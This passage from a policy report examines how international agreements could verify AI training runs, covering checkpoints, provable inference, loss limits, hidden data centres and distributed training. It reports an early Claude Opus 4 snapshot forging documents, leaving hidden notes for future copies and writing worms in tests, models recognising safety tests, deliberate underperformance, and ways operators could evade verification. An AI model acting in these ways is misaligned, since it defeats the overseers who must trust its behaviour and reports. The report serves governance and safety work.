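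With daily checkpoints, rechecking is infeasible on a cluster of that size. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the verifier could repeat 300 of the segments between checkpoints, using 1.2% of the run's computation, and have a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsified 1% of the run's segments. About 1,200 trusted chips could do this rechecking as fast as the run proceeds. But each checkpoint may take up terabytes, so the developer would have to store tens of petabytes or more.

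Shavit suggests that the verifier could instead ask the developer to regenerate intermediate checkpoints on request. This would save storage, but the developer might have to use a large part of its own cluster to answer, which would slow the run.

### What exists at the end of 2026?

FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is the most complete prototype. It checks inference with a cryptographic proof instead of repeating the calculation. A company can commit to a model and then prove that a particular reply came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

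*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70–95 times for proving a reply. If this means 70–95 times the computation used to generate the reply, proving one reply in a thousand would add 7–9.5% to a company's inference computation. A large service could prove a much smaller share, since a few thousand proofs are enough at any scale.

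Earlier systems were much slower. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. An A100 would run the pass itself in well under a second.

| Method | What exists | Measured speed or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Kimpson) | Tests on one H200 and one small model | Median delay of 3.0 seconds |
| Network tap (Cankaya and colleagues) | Design and software simulation | 39 megabits a second in simulation; a typical link carries 100 gigabits |
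| Exact recomputation (Cankaya) | Proof of concept on a model with 4 billion weights | Not yet optimised for speed |
| Cryptographic proof (Anthropic) | Working open-source prototype for inference | 70–95 times overhead |

The gap in the second row is smaller than it looks, because other researchers have already built network switches that remove hidden messages from traffic at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. But the design also needs testing by people trying to defeat it. It works only if guards and sensors ensure no other connection leaves the building.

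None of this is ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Its author is not an expert and used AI heavily in writing it, but the prototypes are unfinished, which supports the conclusion. Better tools would allow the data centres to return to permitted work.

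### Should inference come first?

Researchers disagree about which tools to finish first. According to Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, the AI 2040 project's verification plan recommends starting with inference and moving on to training later. Under an inference-only regime, operators would show that monitored chips run only permitted models, which would support a coordinated pause on training. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

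There are strong technical reasons to start with inference. Replies are short enough to recompute or prove, and they pass through a tap on their way to the user. The rule is also simple. Any training on the monitored chips is a violation, so a signature check can enforce the rule without distinguishing one training run from another.

Lui accepts that inference checks are useful, but warns against putting most of the available technical and political effort into them. One risk is that governments might agree to limit training but refuse to stop it, and would then need tools that nobody had finished. Work on inference checks may not transfer easily to checks on training, either. Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, notes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that some tools can support only one kind of claim, such as that chips are doing only inference, or that training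 follows agreed code and data.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because a model's attempts at tasks are themselves inference. An operator could generate the attempts on chips that pass an inference check, then use those attempts to update the weights elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that current prototypes would probably not prevent this and proposes stricter measures, such as erasing the chips' memory every few minutes. The paper's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way around these measures, unless AI sped up the research. Erasing memory that often looks difficult at present, since Cankaya estimates that wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their drives.

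The choice also affects warning time. Suppose an operator uses the 100,000-chip cluster for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the site may do only inference, the violation begins with the first training step, and an alarm within minutes leaves 29 days to respond. If the agreement allows runs up to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the run is legal until its halfway point, on day 14.5. If the verifier then needs two days to establish that the run has passed the limit, 12.5 days remain. Decision and response took eight days in the earlier illustration, which leaves a margin of 4.5 days.

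On the million-chip cluster, the second half of the run takes less than a day and a half, so it would be over before the verifier finished checking. A verifier that allows training on such a cluster would have to check the run against its declared total continuously and act before the run reached its limit. An inference-only rule avoids that problem, but it also forbids every harmless training run at the site.

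An agreement could limit most data centres to inference and confine permitted training to a few sites with frequent checkpoints, internal taps and a trusted cluster nearby. The verifier would then need the more expensive and less mature checks only at the training sites. It would still have to account for data moving between the two kinds of site, so that inference sites could not supply a reinforcement learning run with more attempts than its developer had declared.

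## How much does a checkpoint reveal about the finished model?

A verifier who has confirmed that a run matches its declaration still doesn't know what the resulting model will be able to do. Checkpoints give some evidence. An inspector can load the unfinished weights and measure how well the model predicts unfamiliar text, how it scores on tests of particular skills, and how it behaves in safety tests, such as whether it deceives its users. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately the finished model will predict text. Skills are harder to forecast, and behaviour can change a great deal late in training.

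### Forecasting the loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this value over every token in text that the developer kept out of training.

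Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), put the scaling law for loss into this formula:

**L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. As the Kempner Institute's *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* explains, such scaling laws come from observation, so each developer must fit its own constants.

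The 10²⁶ FLOP run declared earlier uses 500 billion weights per token and trains on 33 trillion tokens. With the 2022 constants, its final loss would be 1.69 + 0.043 + 0.067 = 1.80.

During a run the number of weights stays fixed, so only the last term changes. Each doubling of the tokens multiplies it by the same factor, and each doubling therefore improves the loss by a constant fraction of the previous improvement. A verifier can use this to make a forecast from three checkpoints without knowing any of the constants. The first three readings below are invented to fit the formula:

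| Share of the run | Day, on 100,000 H100-equivalents | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1.8 | 1.8788 | |
| 1/8 | 3.6 | 1.8530 | 0.0258 |
| 1/4 | 7.2 | 1.8318 | 0.0212 |
| 1/2 (forecast) | 14.5 | 1.814 | 0.0174 |
| Whole run (forecast) | 28.9 | 1.800 | 0.0143 |

The second improvement is 82% of the first, so on day 7 the verifier can forecast the result for day 29 by multiplying by 0.82 twice more. But small errors in the readings grow in the forecast. If the reading on day 3.6 were wrong by 0.001 in either direction, the forecast would move to 1.794 or 1.805. With three readings that end at the halfway point, the same error in the middle one would give a range of 1.797 to 1.802, but the verifier would have to wait another week.

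The developer may measure loss on secret text, while the verifier prefers its own test set. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), the paper behind the Kempner Institute's article, found that loss on one dataset predicts loss on another through a simple curve, even when the training data differ as much as code and ordinary prose. A verifier could probably convert one loss into the other after testing a few models on both datasets.

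### Why a smooth curve can hide a new skill

A model can improve a lot at one skill while its overall loss barely changes, because loss is averaged over all the test text and any one skill is a tiny part of that. *Grouped loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, includes this objection to relying too heavily on the overall figure. Suppose one token in 100,000 concerns a rare kind of software flaw, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The model has learned a lot about the flaw, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00002.

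A skill can also appear suddenly when a task has many steps. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% it succeeds in 90%. The rise from 0.6% to 90% requires the loss on each step to fall by only about 0.05.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. If the probability of the right answer rises from 30% to 35% while that of one wrong answer rises from 25% to 40%, the loss on the right answer falls, but the model now chooses the wrong one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) examined this problem with five model families and twelve benchmarks.

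Forecasts of test scores are sometimes accurate. Researchers who used small models to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion weights came within 2 percentage points on four of eight benchmarks. On the other four, they missed by an average of 6.9 points, and scores also fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints. A verifier who tests a single checkpoint may therefore get an unusually high or low score, so averaging several would be more reliable.

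The usual way to forecast a model's benchmark score is to predict its loss and then convert that loss to a score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that errors in the two steps compound, and that fitting a curve directly to the scores gives better forecasts. The simplest version of that curve assumes a constant ratio of training tokens to weights. During a single run, the number of tokens grows while the number of weights stays fixed, so a verifier would need the paper's more complicated version.

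The study's models had up to 17 billion weights and trained on up to 350 billion tokens. Training a model at both limits would take about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 3,000 times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Performance on common benchmarks is also easier to forecast than the abilities that would concern the parties to an agreement, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Such tasks take many steps, and few test results exist for them.

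### What the last stages of training add

A mid-run checkpoint usually performs worse than the finished model for reasons beyond having seen less text. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers typically keep it high for much of the run and lower it towards the end, when the weights settle and the loss drops. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that had gone through this stage, so the loss at an ordinary mid-run checkpoint tends to be higher than the formula predicts.

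A tester can correct for this by copying the checkpoint and lowering the learning rate over a short stretch of extra training. If that takes a tenth of the computation used so far, a test from the halfway point of the example run needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This would take 145 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, but about a day and a half on the developer's own 100,000 chips. The verifier would therefore have to interrupt the run and supervise the test on the developer's chips.

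Post-training makes a larger difference. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in November 2026 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer replied twelve days later with Anthropic's own figures (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The following comparison comes from an account of Kaplan's article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*). The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

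| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are not comparable with the 1.80 in the earlier example. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Someone who saw only GPT-4o's pretrained checkpoint would have had little reason to expect o3's score. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

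The relationship between pretraining loss and capability is also unstable over longer periods. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best capability score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Yet *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. By contrast, Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, while 机器之心 reports no comparable acceleration in capability scores.

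Cotra and Denain work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A later METR note, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), hypothesises that the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. If this is right, a tester who limits the length of a checkpoint's answers could underestimate some models much more than others.

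Gains from reinforcement learning may be predictable once that stage has begun. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and developed a recipe called ScaleRL. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. They closely forecast the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first half.

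That is useful evidence, but the test problems resembled the training problems, so we can learn little from the forecast about skills the developer was not training. The run was also small enough for the example cluster to repeat in a few hours. Anthropic now trains on thousands of different reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心, and nobody has published a forecast for such a varied mixture. A checkpoint from pretraining doesn't contain even the start of the S-curve.

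The gap between a late checkpoint and the finished model may be fairly small. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user guessed from release dates that some entries on METR's chart of Anthropic's models were different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. Those entries scored 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend. If the guess is right, the small gap fits the general pattern that checkpoints become more informative as the time left to act runs out.

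### When do developers test unfinished models?

Developers' safety frameworks once used growth in computation to decide when to test models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation, more than doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the interval at a fourfold increase or three months, whichever came first, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase. OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped these figures when they revised their frameworks in 2025.

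Such intervals would give a verifier only a few readings. Suppose the count starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and the run ends at 10²⁶:

| Test after every | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold increase | Days 6, 12 and 23 | Hours 14, 28 and 56 |
| Fourfold increase | Day 12 | Hour 28 |
| Sixfold increase | Day 17 | Hour 42 |

If the tests take a week, the run on the larger cluster finishes before the first results arrive. The developer would have to pause at each test, or the verifier would have to rely on quick automatic measurements such as loss.

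In 2026 the best-documented tests, such as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, took place at the start of internal use. OpenAI also monitors models during training, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for lighter tests during development but lets each company choose what triggers them, for example time, computation or stage of development. None of these practices gives an outside verifier a fixed schedule.

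Outsiders have occasionally tested an unfinished model. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic. In scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour, the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

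According to Anthropic's system card, the snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's task. Anthropic had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this. It then trained the model further and judged the final version's deceptive behaviour no more concerning than that of other leading models. Apollo's published results cover only the snapshot, so the comparison with the final model depends mainly on Anthropic's own tests.

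A verifier who had halted the project because of Apollo's findings would have acted on a fault the developer could fix. But the snapshot had the skills to attempt forgery and sabotage, and training a model to refuse doesn't necessarily remove its skills. If a checkpoint passes a capability test, the developer could probably produce a finished model that passes too. A safety test on the same checkpoint shows how that version behaves, and later training can improve or worsen that behaviour.

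### Perplexity as a common limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to propose a rule. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki asks developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as finding a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

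Loss summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a maximum score as benchmarks do. It may also warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw a model with a loss of about 0.76 start producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

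OpenAI's models may soon reach that range. 机器之心 gives the loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model as 0.732. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. The estimate uses only a few recent models, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

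A loss limit would have a great advantage over a compute threshold because it would account for better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. A verifier who only counted chip-hours would see nothing unusual about such a run, but the run's loss would show that the model was exceptionally strong.

Kaplan nevertheless argues against making loss the main limit, because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. On the OpenAI figures above, a limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

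A developer can also easily make loss worse on purpose. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or training for something other than predicting the next token. Either could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. Making a model look weaker on capability tests would hurt the developer more, because it would have to either offer a worse product or tell a lie that an auditor might discover.

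Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

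Even honest loss figures are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.57. Dividing by the number of characters instead solves this part of the problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

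Kaplan's remaining objection is that if an agreement limited only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. 机器之心 reports some early evidence that stronger pretraining helps alignment. Among four Claude models that went through post-training together, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. But the strongest model was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested, which may partly explain its lower score.

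Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI. They expect that a limit would let unused algorithms build up, as would a delay to training runs. They also think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability tests after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan would also have independent evaluators work inside the companies and require a waiting period before new models help with capabilities research.

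If an agreement forbade any model with a loss below 1.805 on the verifier's test set, the example run on 100,000 chips would cross that limit on day 22. The forecast on day 7 would give 15 days' warning, exactly as long as confirmation, decision and response took in the earlier illustration, leaving no margin. That forecast is also too rough to justify a halt, since an error of 0.001 in one reading could put the final loss just above the limit. The forecast is clearer by the halfway point, but only eight days remain before the run crosses the limit. On the million-chip cluster, the first forecast comes 17 hours into the run, and the run crosses the limit a day and a half later.

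The parties could gain more time by using loss to check the declaration. Developers already forecast a large run's loss from small runs, and could declare the expected curve along with the planned computation. The verifier could then object to the plan before training began. If the measured loss later fell much faster than declared, the developer would have to explain whether it had used more computation, a different model or a better algorithm. A developer could try to hide this by artificially raising the loss, so the check depends on access to the training code.

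### Can the verifier trust the results?

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives evidence that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model that recognises a safety test may also behave differently than it would in ordinary use, and OpenAI reports that its newer models can often recognise tests. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic replies from simulated tools can reveal that a scenario is a test. Pachocki expects the problem to grow as loss falls.

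A good safety result is much weaker evidence for a verifier than a bad one. A checkpoint that sabotages its task in a test has shown that it can and sometimes will, while one that behaves well may be safe or may have noticed the test. A model could also hide a skill by doing badly on purpose. An inspector who has the weights can check for this by briefly training a copy on the task and testing it again, but someone who can only send the model questions cannot. Loss on fixed text is probably less affected by these problems, because the tester reads the model's probabilities directly instead of asking it to carry out a task.

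The operator might also hand over a weaker checkpoint from another run. The verifier would need to match the file to fingerprints taken from the chips, or use chips with built-in hardware for proving what the chips have done, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

Even sound results may be difficult to report. Anthropic gave outside researchers unusually deep access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Rival governments would have at least as much reason for secrecy, so before a run they would need to agree on which measurements the verifier could share and how much detail would be enough to support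 an alarm.

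## Which training runs would go unnoticed while under way?

Declarations, power meters and checkpoints help only if the verifier knows about the chips and the job is large enough to fall under a rule. An operator could train on chips that nobody has reported, divide the work among sites too small to monitor, or build a model through many jobs that each stay below the limit. Each method would leave some evidence, and the amount depends mainly on the number of chips involved.

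### Hidden data centres

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Larger sites can be recognised by their cooling equipment. The chips may fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but removing 10 MW of heat usually takes large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

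Smaller sites use more ordinary equipment. The last two columns below use the 40% efficiency assumed earlier:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | FLOP in 29 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | The same, on a smaller scale | 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
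| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Electricity records don't help much in finding the smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. Millions of American businesses also have loads in the 100 kW range. An operator with its own generators might not appear in a utility's records.

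The 10 MW limit rests on one small study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the study. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

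Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most roughly a million frontier chips, counted in H100-equivalents. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but roughly a million of these. A single cluster of that size would draw about a gigawatt, which would be hard to hide, so the realistic danger is several smaller sites.

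Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 15% of chips were at sites Epoch AI had located, but that figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's database covered 13 large American sites. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI works from public sources and governments could declare their sites when they joined an agreement.

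Coverage is thinnest in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps Epoch AI's data, shows only three Chinese sites among the 86. Large sites there can still be covered, however. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images, that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for computing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which one estimate puts at more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s in 2024 alone.

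### Why the search for hidden sites fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding existing ones that nobody declared. If algorithms improve so that a dangerous model needs only a tenth as many chips, monitors on known chips would work as well as before. Tracking new chips would also remain feasible, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. But a hidden site could be a tenth of the size, so it would give off weaker signs and have far more buildings to blend in with.

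Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train in 29 days today could be trained in the same time on 10,000 chips about two years from now, and on 1,000 two years after that. A cluster of 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

Small hidden sites are slow, which partly offsets this. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 289 days. If an informant exposed the site halfway through, more than four months would remain to respond. Even with a perfect meter on a declared million-chip cluster, there would be less than three days.

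### Runs spread over many small sites

An operator with enough hidden chips could spread them across many sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW. They argue that if this raised the cost by 30%, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

Ordinary training can't work over the internet because the chips exchange gradients at every step. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Compressing the exchanged data reduces the traffic further. Covenant-72B's developers, who trained the 72-billion-weight model over the internet, compressed these exchanges 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

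Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how far an evader could take this under MIRI's draft treaty, which requires registration of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The draft also treats machines as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits a second, a speed that few connections outside data centres reach. Rahman gave each site 16 H100-equivalents or slightly less, an internet connection of 100 megabits a second, and up to 740 days to train:

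| Training computation | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column falls behind because a small site has too little memory for a large model. The evader has to train a smaller model on more text than is efficient. At 10²⁶ FLOP, this wastes about four-fifths of the computation.

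The bottom row is the least certain. Rahman estimated the losses from experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion weights, and Covenant-72B used only 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The 740-day run also makes sense only if an agreement has slowed the whole field, since the model would otherwise be obsolete before training finished. The evader would need more than four times as many chips to finish in six months.

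A verifier could not expect to find a network of training sites by watching internet traffic. In Rahman's simulation, a site can take part in a run above 10²⁵ FLOP while sending less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average upload speed of an American household. The traffic is also encrypted, so the verifier could not read its contents.

MIRI responded by adding a memory limit to its draft. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would now have to register. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) states that the limit nearly doubles the cost of evasion and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's full report, published a month later, puts the extra cost at about 50% for 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit does not affect the two-site run in the first row, because each site has 16 H100s and so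 does not exceed it.

MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. This argument is persuasive for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but much weaker at 10²⁵, because a small team could look after 34 sites, or even 170 if the number rose fivefold. Two people could probably run the operation that reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which MIRI's ban begins.

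An operator could also rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each part of the run below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with splitting bank deposits to avoid anti-money-laundering rules. These chips are not hidden, so the cloud companies could expose the run by pooling their records, provided they know who their customers really are.

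### Slowing the links between known chips

On chips it can reach, a verifier could make distributed training impractical by limiting how fast data moves between groups of chips. The idea relies on the difference between gradients and text. Scher and Thiergart calculated the traffic for groups of 128 H100s, using Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights:

- Ordinary training needs about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.
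- Low-communication training, with exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times rarer, needs about 13 megabytes a second.
- Serving users takes about 85 kilobytes a second.

A suggested data-transfer limit of 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit) leaves room for users' requests and slows even low-communication training about 100-fold. At that rate, loading the model would take 75 days, so the verifier would have to allow occasional faster transfers and check what they contain.

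Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype for MIRI with four GPUs in two machines. Training sent 2–3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text queries sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to their alarm level of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. They then trained with DiLoCo, exchanging data only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a burst of at least 150 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm.

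The prototype's software runs on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify its reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that the limit may not work for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or for methods that train only a small fraction of the weights.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a much looser limit, 1 gigabit a second for each group of 72 GPUs. It also proposes sending users' requests to randomly chosen groups so that the groups can't easily pass work to each other. The company estimates a slowdown of at least 350-fold for a model ten times larger than today's biggest, but an AI research tool produced that estimate. Nobody has tested the design, and it offers less protection against smaller models, which may fit within a single group.

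A 100-fold slowdown would stretch the 29-day example run to about eight years. On a million chips, the same run would go from 2.9 days to 290, which a patient government might accept. The limit doesn't slow training inside a group, so a single group of 128 H100s would still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven and a half months. Link limits are therefore much better suited to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP than to MIRI's.

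### Development with no single large run

A developer can also make progress without any run that stands out. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), final runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training of models that a company released, account for only a small part of what three companies spent on computation for research and development:

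| Company | Period of spending | Total | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, to generating training data, and to models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of operations is probably higher because experiments use chips less efficiently. The estimates also have wide margins of error, and nobody has published comparable figures for the frontier models of 2026.

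A company could hide a forbidden run among all this other work. Suppose it uses the 100,000-chip cluster only for research and spends 10% of its chip-hours on final runs. A further run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 8% of the year's chip-hours, less than a tenth of what already goes to experiments and data. A power meter would show a site training models all year, as its owner had declared. To find the extra run, an auditor would need the company's job records and some way to check them.

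Experiments also matter because they produce methods that reduce the computation the next run needs. Denain and Wu suggest that a company copying the leaders can skip much of this work. The evidence is weak, since MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not. If Denain and Wu are right, an imitator could reach a given capability with much less total computation, leaving a verifier less to find.

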